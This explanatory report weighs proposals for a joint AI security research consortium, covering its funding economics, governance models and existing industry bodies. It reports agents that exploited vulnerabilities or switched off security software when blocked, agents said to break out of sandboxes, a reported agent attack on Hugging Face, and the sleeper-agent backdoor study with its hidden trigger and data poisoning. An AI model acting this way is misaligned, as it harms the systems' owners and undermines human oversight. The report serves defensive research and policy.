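# An industry-funded, independent consortium for AI security research: the proposals and what one would need to succeed

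## What is being proposed, and what would the consortium do?

In a research consortium, several organisations, often competitors, jointly fund and carry out research. The natural members of an AI consortium would be the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose models. They would research AI security, which means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks carried out by or with AI. Researchers and think-tanks have published plans for shared bodies in or near this field since at least 2023. The plans differ on who should join and who should pay, and most rely on governments much more than the phrase "industry-funded" suggests.

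### What AI security covers

A decade ago, "AI security" mostly meant finding inputs that fool an image classifier, or corrupting the data it learns from. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term widened once language models began to write code and act with some autonomy. Its definition includes protecting models, measuring how much a model helps a hacker, setting security standards, using AI to build better defensive tools, and containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that may turn malicious.

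A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable target for thieves because whoever copies them has the model. An employee with the right access could in principle steal them in minutes, and Gekker and colleagues treat such insiders as one of the largest risks. They cite the case of a former Google engineer whom an American court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and training software, though not weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* summarises the standard way of grading defences, developed by the research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights and defined five security levels, the fifth being good enough to withstand the most capable states. Gekker and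 colleagues estimate that a laboratory could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private funding. Level 5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies.

A saboteur could also tamper with a model's training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think-tank, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to slip backdoors (deliberate weaknesses that let an attacker in) into code it wrote, but only when its instructions contained a secret trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. The behaviour survived when they applied the standard methods for making models safe. The researchers called such models "sleeper agents". A saboteur might not need to enter the developer's network, since planting the right text where the developer collects training data could be enough. IFP insists that the threat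 is already real and points to Russian websites that publish propaganda to influence training data. That is much cruder than a hidden trigger, and IFP gives no example of a sleeper agent in a model that people use.

For attacks by AI agents there is a real case. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* recounts. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the worry as groups of agents that "break out of a sandbox", an isolated test environment, and do things that nobody asked of them. Gekker and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents on harmless assignments met an obstacle and responded by exploiting vulnerabilities or switching off security software. (Irregular, the company that ran those experiments, employs three of the paper's authors.)

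AI security and AI safety overlap on this last kind of attack. Safety research is mostly about systems that do harm without anyone intending it, while security research assumes an adversary. When the adversary is the AI system itself, the two fields develop the same defenses. Gekker and colleagues plan to study agents that attack the computers hosting them, and they say nearly all of that work would be just as useful if no human had directed the agent to attack. Research on detecting sleeper agents also serves both fields, because a test that exposes a planted trigger might also expose harmful behavior that the model learned by accident. A consortium would still have to decide which safety research falls outside its scope, since some safety questions, such as which values a model should have, have no obvious security component.

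### What kind of body a research consortium is

A research consortium runs its own research programme, and all its members can use the results. Its researchers may be its own employees, or they may be on secondment, working there for a fixed period while their company continues to employ them. Several other kinds of organisation could be mistaken for a consortium. A trade association represents its members before governments and the public, and any research it pays for tends to serve that purpose. A standards body writes specifications for others to follow. An auditor examines one company at a time against a set of criteria and reports on that company. A grant fund gives money to outside researchers, but it has no laboratory and normally no access to its funders' systems.

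Real organisations do not fit these types neatly. The SL5 Task Force, run by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, brings together about 50 people from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government. Its main product is a draft technical standard for level 5, so it resembles a standards body, but it also plans to build working prototypes of the missing security measures. Its stated aim is for American laboratories to be able to activate level 5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. If frontier developers jointly funded the prototype work and lent the task force engineers, it would be close to being a consortium.

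### The proposals

The clearest call for rivals to build security tools together is a single sentence in IFP's brief on sleeper agents. IFP argues that there are too few top researchers for every frontier laboratory to develop the tools separately, so one joint effort should produce "a single set of tools" for all of them. However, IFP proposes a federal AI Security Office rather than an industry body. It would start with a pilot funded by $250 million of public money, which Congress could later expand into a programme of several billion dollars.

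The office would run a red team, which would try to corrupt how laboratories select their data and refine their models after the main training run, and a blue team, which would try to detect this and build defences. IFP's precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an American government exercise that probed military networks and civilian infrastructure, exposed weak points and poor coordination, and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense would choose the director, and a committee of three senior officials would vote each quarter on new projects and on moving money between projects. The office would have under 200 staff and do roughly 80 per cent of its work through outside contracts, including contracts with the laboratories. The laboratories would therefore be contractors and test subjects, but not owners, and the office would have no power to compel them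 to take part. IFP presents the plan as a way to improve security without regulation, and notes that laboratories have shown interest in reliability as long as the work does not slow them down. That conditional interest is a weak basis for expecting them to share some of their most closely guarded secrets, which the office would need to test how they select training data.

Another group of proposals would confine the work to secure facilities. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) consider a laboratory shared by several countries. According to an October 2025 summary in the trade publication PYMNTS, they weigh its merits against those of a national "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). They draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as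 an example for its governance, and discuss how to protect proprietary research, prevent leaks and respond if the work reveals a global threat.

High-containment biological laboratories show that rival institutions can accept very strict shared procedures when the material is frightening enough. But a pathogen has to get out physically, whereas somebody can copy model weights over a network and leave the originals in place, so airlocks and protective suits have no direct counterpart. A similar but older plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), acknowledges that concentrating research in one place to keep it secret could make it inefficient, and that a variety of groups would probably progress faster. It suggests a compromise, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It would also bind scientists with non-compete clauses, so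 that they could not join similar AI projects after leaving. Such clauses would make a consortium owned by competing companies almost unworkable, because a company is unlikely to second its best security engineers if they cannot return to their old work.

*AI Security Priorities*, the third main source, is more a ranked list of what the field should do than a design for a consortium. It is the closest thing to a collective view, so its method matters. Gekker and colleagues invited 30 experts to scoping interviews, and five accepted. The interviews produced a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met in a workshop, where they added ideas, merged duplicates and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted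 the existing public efforts in each area.

The authors stretched the importance scores before averaging them, so that 1 to 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A top mark therefore counts ten times as much as the mark below it. They then calculated

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The "+1" stands for the new project, and the formula assumes that all efforts in an area share its value equally.

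In the published ranking, information and incident sharing comes second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Public-private partnerships for security come sixth for importance and are not on the cost-effectiveness list. The first result gives less support for a members' body than its rank suggests, because the entry combines three ideas that were scored separately. Its importance rank comes from governments passing threat intelligence to laboratories, which scored 46.75, and its cost-effectiveness rank comes from protocols for reporting incidents. The idea closest to a consortium was an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which companies in one sector exchange reports of threats and incidents. It came seventh for importance, at 37.89, with a cost-effectiveness of only 0.08.

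The exact rankings also mean little. On the stretched scale, the scores for a typical leading project have a standard deviation of about 45 points. With at most fourteen raters, each average has a standard error of around 12, about as large as the gap between first place (46.89) and tenth (35.20). The exercise can probably separate the top of the list from the bottom, but it cannot show whether an ISAC matters more than a partnership.

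The cost-effectiveness scores also need care when used to decide what a consortium should do. The highest score, 2.29, went to an online hub of security resources, which had the lowest importance score of any project on either list. Confidential computing, a way of protecting weights while a model runs, scored 42.73 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The formula gives lower scores to projects that are hard or that many groups have already started. This suits a small team choosing what to do next year. For a consortium that exists to pool large sums, the lowest-scoring projects are among the better candidates, provided that they are hard because of their scale and not because nobody knows how to do them.

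Some of the authors also have declared financial interests. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to frontier developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists recommendations that could enlarge the company's market: red-teaming specifications (red-teaming means attacking a system to test it), audit protocols, security standards, and public-private partnerships. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and the disclosure notes that the recommendations on agents could likewise enlarge its market. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had biased the results. The case for partnerships deserves closer scrutiny than the case for information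 sharing, which is not among the declared interests.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who staffs it | Who sets the agenda | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI Security Office (IFP) | US government: $250 million for a pilot, more if Congress agrees | Fewer than 200 office staff, plus contractors, including the laboratories | A director chosen by two cabinet secretaries, with three officials voting on budgets | No ownership rule; the office can classify or declassify tools and data |
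| Joint international laboratory (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | A project shared by countries; no funding split in the published summary | Not in the published summary | A governing structure that draws on high-containment biology laboratories | Not in the published summary, which mentions protection for proprietary research |
| Public-private partnership (Gekker and colleagues) | Government and companies share costs | Government supplies secure sites and counterintelligence; companies do the research | Both sides jointly | No fixed rule; intellectual property protection serves as an incentive to join |
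| AI information sharing centre (Gekker and colleagues) | Members, probably through fees | A dedicated professional organisation | Open: membership and decision rules still need design | Members see reports according to access tiers |

None of these proposals combines joint funding by the companies, shared staff, competitive pay and a duty to share information. The sharing centre is the only body in the table that would be funded by members' fees, and it would pass on reports rather than do long-term research. The largest gap in the proposals is pay. IFP wants a Silicon Valley office so that the government can hire people who will not move to the East Coast, but the office would not help the government match the salaries those people already earn.

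Other proposals cover parts of the design. Chatham House (2026) wants developers to build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies, because private companies hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) discusses who should produce public-interest research on AI in cyberspace and how to steer investment towards it. There are also plans for a mutual insurer, an endowed institute and a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The full design therefore combines parts of several proposals: IFP's shared tools, the joint laboratory's containment, the partnerships' cost-sharing, and the sharing centre's fees and reporting rules. Secondment and competitive pay are added from outside these proposals.

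### What the body might work on

A sensible programme would favour problems that every member has, that no member makes its living from solving, and that need more than one company's models or machines to study properly. On that test, these are the likeliest projects:

- Confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but the chip must decrypt them to run the model, and at that moment an intruder on the machine could copy them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed part of the processor. The chip first proves which program it is running, and it receives the key only if that program is on an approved list. The workshop's raters disagreed less about this project than about any other on the two lists.

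- A tamper-resistant module for weights. This would be purpose-built hardware that stores the weights and runs the model on them without ever handing them over. Designing such a device once for everyone makes more sense than five secret attempts, and suppliers would have a bigger market for it.

- Detection of tampered models. One team would plant a hidden trigger in a test model, by poisoning its training data or by interfering later in training. Another team would receive the model, perhaps mixed in with clean ones, and try to find the trigger without knowing what it is. IFP reckoned that there was no known strategy for detecting or preventing this kind of sabotage. It thought an existing American research programme, TrojAI, was aimed at the right problem but was too small and too distant from the laboratories. Members could supply the realistic models that such a programme lacks.

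- Secure containment for test agents. Researchers would build a sealed copy of a company network, complete with passwords and security software, give agents difficult assignments inside it, and record which controls held when the agents tried to get round them. Gekker and colleagues suggest including groups of agents that attack one another, and they point out where the threat differs from a human intruder: an agent can run thousands of probes at once without tiring, but it cannot plug in a USB stick or read a password from a notebook. After the Hugging Face attack it would be hard for any frontier developer to argue that this is somebody else's problem.

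- Permission systems for agents. The aim here is a common way to state what an agent may touch, enforce it in software and leave a record that an auditor can follow. The workshop put this third for importance. Agents from different companies will increasingly meet on the same systems, which is a good reason not to have a separate scheme for each.

- Prototypes for whole data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology already plans security measures at the scale of a computing cluster, and a consortium could pay for the expensive stage at which engineers install them on working machines and find out how much they slow everything down.

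- Secure code generation, with some doubts. Training models to write safer code came fifth for importance, and the whole economy would gain from it. But frontier developers sell coding models in competition with one another, so they may want to keep the best methods to themselves. A shared set of tests for insecure code is a more realistic joint product than a shared training method.

- Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system cannot take a particular action, such as copying its own weights out of the building. This is the longest shot of the eight. It scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, and a company with a product to ship next quarter has little reason to begin.

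## Why might rival developers do too little of this research on their own?

A developer that funds security research bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Economists expect companies to spend too little on such work, even when their leaders are sensible and well informed. How far this holds for AI security depends on who benefits from a project, who would suffer without it, and how much time it takes from other work.

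### Where the benefits and losses fall

When a developer's researchers work out how to find a hidden trigger in a trained model, rivals can get the defence without paying for the research, which economists call free riding. If the researchers publish the method, every rival can read it. If they keep it secret, rivals will probably still learn much of it, because researchers change employers and a supplier that builds a security feature for one developer will want to sell it to the others.

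Public trust spreads between companies in much the same way. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Kraprayoon (2025) cites a poll in which only 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI, and argues that this low trust slows AI adoption. Someone who hears about a break-in at one AI company may well think less of the others, so each developer's precautions also protect its competitors' sales.

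Many of the losses from poor security also fall on people who have no say in how much a developer spends on it. If thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities had not yet identified the attackers, but the department had to deal with the damage whichever tools they used. British taxpayers, rather than developers, are also paying £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

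Security work can also slow a developer down. An engineer who spends three months on containment is not working on the next product during that time, and a pre-release security check can delay the release. If a rival ships first, customers may sign with the rival and stay there. A developer may therefore skip a measure even if it would cost no money. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, gives competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate. A consortium would only partly help. Its staff could do the research, but each member would still have to install the result, test it and perhaps accept slower models.

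### An illustrative example

Suppose a security method costs $30 million to develop and would save each of three developers $15 million. The method is worth developing, because together they would save $45 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $15 million, so none of them does. If all three split the cost, each pays $10 million and comes out $5 million ahead.

Suppose one of the three developers leaves. It still gets the method, because results spread. The other two each pay $15 million and save $15 million, so they only break even.

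| Developers who pay | Gain to each payer | Gain to each developer that does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Three | $5 million | (nobody in this position) |
| Two | Nothing | $15 million |
| One | Loss of $15 million | $15 million |
| None | (nobody in this position) | Nothing |

The developer that leaves gains three times as much as it would by staying, but only if the other two carry on. Since those two would only break even, they would have little reason to continue, and a small cost overrun would put them at a loss. If the third developer expects them to give up, it gains nothing by leaving and does better to stay and gain $5 million.

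The temptation to leave is more dangerous when the research is more valuable. Suppose the method saved each developer $20 million. If one member left, the other two could split the cost and still gain $5 million each, so they would probably carry on. The member that left would gain $20 million, compared with $10 million if it had stayed. The founders could make every payment conditional on all the others, so that a departure ends the project. But a member thinking of leaving knows that the other two will be tempted to go ahead anyway if they badly want the method.

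Developers could also withhold the results from anyone who does not pay. That can work for a patented chip, but it partly defeats the purpose of most security research. A thief who wants a powerful model will go to the developer with the weakest defences, and the stolen model is just as dangerous whoever trained it.

Suppose the method also prevents $60 million of losses to hospitals, government departments and other companies. The members would not count these savings, because the losses would not be theirs. They would count only the $45 million they would save between them, so they would still have reason to pay for the project if it cost $30 million. If it cost $60 million, they would turn it down, although it would prevent $105 million of losses in total. They would do so even if every member were honest and nobody tried to free ride.

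More generally, let $C$ be the cost of a project, $b$ the saving to each of $n$ developers, and $E$ the losses that it prevents for everyone else. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
b > C &: \text{a developer gains even if it pays alone}\\
nb > C &: \text{the developers gain if they all share the cost}\\
nb + E > C &: \text{the project is worth doing for society}
\end{aligned}
$$

If $b$ is $15 million, there are three developers and $E$ is $60 million, a consortium would fund projects costing between $15 million and $45 million that no developer would fund alone. Projects costing between $45 million and $105 million are also worth doing, but the consortium would not fund them. Below $15 million, each developer could justify the work by itself, and all three would probably duplicate it in secret. A consortium would save them money on these projects, but the research would happen without one.

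Real developers also differ in size. If they saved $25 million, $15 million and $5 million instead of equal amounts, the total would be the same, but an equal fee of $10 million would leave the smallest developer worse off for joining. Nobody knows $b$ or $E$ this precisely in advance, either.

### Which research companies already fund

Developers still have reasons to protect themselves. A developer loses directly if someone steals its weights, and a court may hold it liable for a failure. Kraprayoon points out that AI companies also need good security to sell to large businesses and regulated industries, and that they have strong incentives to fix failures that hurt their own income, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad service.

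These motives probably lead developers to do a good deal of ordinary security work, including defending against common criminals, controlling which employees can access the weights, and fixing flaws that customers notice. Developers also have a reason to train models to write safer code, since they can charge more for models that do. A consortium that spent its budget on such work would mostly be paying for what its members would have done anyway.

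Kraprayoon expects larger gaps in three areas. The first is the basic science of how capabilities emerge as models grow, which is expensive and brings in little money soon. The second is defence against hostile states, which takes years to develop and on which companies may fail to coordinate unless suppliers can see future demand. For instance, a chip designer has little reason to build a tamper-resistant module for model weights until it knows that several developers will buy one. The third is harm that arises when many agents interact. If agents from two companies together cause a failure that neither would have caused alone, it may be unclear who is liable, which leaves neither company much reason to study the problem beforehand.

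By this reasoning, the best candidates for joint funding among the projects described earlier are confidential computing, secure hardware, data-centre prototypes, formal verification and tests with agents from several developers. Permission systems for agents are held back by a lack of agreement rather than a lack of money, since each developer may be willing to pay for one but would prefer its own design to become the standard.

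Developers may do plenty of containment research but share too little of it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, every frontier developer has a strong private reason to keep its own agents contained. It has a much weaker reason to tell competitors what went wrong, and the losses from an escape can still fall on others.

The evidence that companies do too little is not very strong. Kraprayoon writes that progress is not keeping pace with AI development, but gives no figures for what companies spend. The best-known outside tests come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that they needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest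 chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham cited a letter in November 2026 in which the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

These findings show that the defences are poor, but not that developers spend too little on them. The defences could be just as poor if developers were spending generously on a problem that nobody knows how to solve. To tell whether underspending is the cause, someone would have to compare what developers spend on preventing failures that hurt them with what they spend on preventing failures that are equally hard to prevent but hurt outsiders.

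Other industries offer some indirect support. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies and industry bodies set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. But those regimes make companies adopt protections, which is a different problem from inventing them, since a hospital, for example, may neglect a security measure that is already well known.

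### If AI systems do the research

The shortage of top researchers, on which IFP based its case for joint tools, may matter less as AI improves. In spring 2026, the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours, according to The New York Times. Finding weaknesses is also a large part of defensive research. The British government is already putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI tools to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

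If AI agents can do much of the work, research gets cheaper and some projects no longer need a consortium. If automation cut the cost of the $30 million method in the earlier example to $12 million, a single developer could pay for it alone and come out $3 million ahead. Each developer would still prefer that a rival pay, but the research would no longer depend on an agreement between them. For tasks that agents do well, such as searching code for known kinds of flaws, the case for pooling scarce researchers may become quite weak.

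The shortage would instead be of the most capable models, the computing time to run thousands of agents, and people who can tell whether the agents' results are right. Developers have the strongest models before anyone else, so an outside laboratory that had to wait for public releases would fall further behind as automation improved. Its founders would need to bargain at least as hard for early access to models as for staff. Some of the work would also stay slow. Agents can design a secure server rack, but somebody has to build it, install it in a working data centre and see what breaks.

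A single company would also find it difficult to tell whether it can trust its own models with security work. If a developer uses its own model to design the containment for the next one, a hidden fault in the first model could end up in the design. Members of a consortium could have models from different companies check one another's work and have people review the disagreements. These checks could still miss faults that all the models share because developers train them in similar ways and on similar data.

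Cheaper research would not reduce the losses that fall on outsiders or shorten the delay when a company installs a defence. The UK institute's letter described an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models, The Straits Times reported. If that is right, defenders could have better tools but need them sooner.

### Why should companies pay, and not taxpayers?

Outsiders receive much of the benefit, which is an obvious reason to fund the research publicly. Kraprayoon says the market will undersupply it by default and proposes that the US government lead it. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, would jointly run a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, using flexible contracts to avoid much of the usual administration.

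Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially, while the government could use the results freely for its own purposes. For secure computing clusters and other projects with clear technical milestones, the government could give suppliers the demand they are waiting for by promising in advance to buy the product if someone develops it.

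The money involved is modest. Kraprayoon suggests moving 5 to 10 per cent of agencies' existing AI research funds into security and reliability, and creating a fellowship that would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. The agencies could begin on a smaller scale without new legislation.

The British government spends more on its AI Security Institute than the US government spends on the American counterpart. The institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing by May 2026, according to The New York Times. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million, almost two years' spending at that rate. HM Treasury says the money is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The American counterpart, called the Center for Advancing Innovation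 and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, as the Associated Press reported.

A common reason for preferring industry money is speed. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she is kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Kraprayoon similarly complains about American bureaucracy, and wants fast grants partly for that reason. But the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, so a public body can evidently work quickly once it has the staff and access to the model. Rival companies might well be slower, because they must agree on a budget, a research agenda and who owns the results.

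The stronger objection is that the institute has limited access. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how developers train their top models, which rules out a good deal of research on tampered training data. Staff seconded from the developers would at least know where to look. But a consortium would not necessarily get more access, because a developer might show a government laboratory something it would never show a competitor.

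Public bodies are also vulnerable to politics, including other countries' politics. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies not to give new models to the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warning against assuming that this access is permanent "when you're reliant on someone else's technology".

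The episode is a poor argument for an industry body. The institute never ran out of money, but it had no right to the models. Developers share them under voluntary agreements, so the White House needed only to make a request. It could make the same request of an industry-funded laboratory with foreign researchers. Company money also carries its own political risk, because a new chief executive can cancel a contribution as easily as a new minister can cut a budget.

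A better argument for making companies pay is one of fairness. They create much of the risk and earn the profits, so a taxpayer who funds all the research is subsidising them. The usual counter-argument is that people who benefit from protection should help to pay for it. The illustrative $60 million project suggests a way to combine these positions. The developers would save $45 million, so they could pay up to that amount without losing anything. The public would have to add only $15 million to prevent $60 million of losses to outsiders. (A compulsory levy on developers could raise the difference instead.)

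Britain is trying a mixture of this sort in a neighbouring field. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models, and Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Two competitors are therefore backing the same laboratory, but mostly with their own products, which may cost them far less than the stated amounts. The laboratory is also not asking them to reveal weaknesses in their own security.

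### Voluntary research or binding rules

Even when the public funds research, developers can ignore the findings. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to get frontier developers to protect their systems. The four differ mainly in how strongly they compel developers to act.

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law covering every high-risk developer. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would inspect them, government testers would try to break in, and the authorities could suspend a company's operations. Under a milder approach, only developers that want to sell to the federal government would need authorisation. In the industry-led version, a consortium would certify its members after outside audits, and its strongest sanctions would be to withdraw the certificate and publish the failure. The last model is self-regulation, with the government helping by sharing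 intelligence, testing security and vetting staff. The paper rates them as follows.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

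These scores are the authors' judgements, informed by their case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried the options on AI developers. Certification scores higher than self-regulation on security and compliance and equally well on burden, but the scale is probably too coarse to show that it is the better option overall, because an audit clearly gives a company more work.

The low score for industry-led certification is only an indirect warning for a research consortium. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary certifier to weaken its requirements so that companies will join. A research consortium can attract members without doing worse science. It would be more likely to ask them for smaller contributions or less disclosure, which could make its results worse.

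Many campaigners think binding rules should now replace voluntary arrangements. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the leaders and members of the US Senate. The signatories asked for a law that would let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and for states to remain free to go further than Congress. They complained that the companies themselves decide how far their recent transparency promises extend. In their view, the summer's incidents with AI agents had made the need for a law obvious.

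The letter does not discuss joint research or rule out a consortium. But its signatories would have good reason to object if developers offered one in place of regulation, because IFP presented its own plan as a way to improve security without regulating. A regulator also cannot require a defence that does not yet exist. Gekker and colleagues estimated that protection against the most capable states would take at least five years, so a law demanding it immediately would only put every developer in breach.

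If a method is feasible to develop, binding rules could make a consortium easier to sustain. In the earlier example of a $30 million method, if a developer without it faced a $20 million penalty, the method would be worth $35 million to each developer, enough for any of them to buy it alone. Three could share the cost and gain $25 million each. A developer that could copy the result would still prefer to free ride. But if one left, the other two would gain $20 million each instead of breaking even, so the research would still go ahead. The rule would also apply to every competitor, so a developer that delayed a release to comply would have less reason to fear that a rival would ship first.

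## What do the industry's existing joint bodies already do?

Frontier developers already meet in several joint bodies, and anyone who proposes another should be able to explain what those leave undone. They write guidance, share software and, in one case, give research grants. Only the grant-maker has clearly pooled companies' money for research, and its fund is tiny by the industry's standards. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted a rush of new alliances and joint statements, but companies have mostly been asked to contribute tools and signatures.

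### The Frontier Model Forum and its research fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for frontier AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes reports on safety practices and brings together specialists from its member companies. The companies have also agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum has no regulatory power over its members.

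The Forum supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million since October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Britain's AI Security Institute spends more than that every two months. The fund's money came from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum gives only a combined total, so the companies' share is unclear. Even if they had contributed all of it, each would have paid roughly $1 million per year.

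The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first beginning in April 2024. For the second, it invited proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), and received more than 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million, or roughly half a million dollars each. A university group can do a lot with that much money, but it would cover little of the cost of a prototype secure data centre.

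Judging by their titles, three of the 11 projects are directly about cybersecurity. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is measuring the risk from agents that can operate a computer. Morgan State University is comparing people's performance on cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the company Nemesys Insights is running a similar comparison for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Several other projects deal with biological threats. Two look at groups of interacting agents, an area where Kraprayoon expected companies to do too little. None of the titles mentions protecting model weights or detecting tampered models.

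The likely reason is access as much as money. An outside grantee can study how a released model behaves, but cannot test a data centre's defences without an invitation, or search a model's weights for a hidden trigger without access to them. One of the winners, Apollo Research, is building "black box" monitors for scheming, which judge from an agent's outward behaviour whether it is secretly working against its instructions. These monitors don't need access to the model's internal workings, so the same one could work on models from several developers.

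The fund has also lost its outside manager. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered it at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, has run the fund directly ever since. The Forum may choose projects as fairly as Meridian did, but a researcher whose findings would embarrass a member has some reason to worry. The closure may also have slowed the grants. About a year passed between the call for proposals and the announcement of the winners, although some of them may have received their money earlier. A year is a long time in this field because a test designed for one generation of models can be too easy for the next.

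The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The second round took about half of the original sum, so there is probably less than $5 million left, and the Forum announced no new contributions alongside the grants. The fund is a precedent for a consortium in that four rivals pooled money for outside research, but they have not yet shown that they will replenish it.

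### Bodies that write guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader membership and a more practical purpose. Adkins and Venables (2024), then senior security executives at Google, announced it for the company in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. Google founded it with 13 other organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and smaller companies such as the security firm Chainguard. OASIS Open, an established standards organisation, hosts the coalition.

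It began with three workstreams. One deals with the software supply chain, meaning the code, data and earlier models that go into an AI product. Its members want to extend an existing system of provenance records to AI models. A provenance record is a signed statement of what went into a piece of software and how it was built. If every model came with one, a customer could check that nobody had swapped or altered the model on its way from the developer. The record would be less help against the sleeper agents described earlier. If a saboteur had planted text on a website before the developer collected it, the record would correctly list the dataset but not show that it was poisoned.

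Another workstream is writing a framework to help security teams decide which defences to invest in as AI makes attackers more capable. The third, on governance, plans to produce a classification of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard that companies can use to assess themselves.

Employees of the member companies can write all of this in committee, so the coalition does not need a laboratory or a large budget, and its founders announced neither. Checklists may well prevent more break-ins than advanced research does, because many companies that use AI have not taken even basic precautions. But checklists only help companies apply existing defences, and the projects that looked most suitable for joint funding, such as tamper-resistant hardware for weights, involve defences that still have to be developed.

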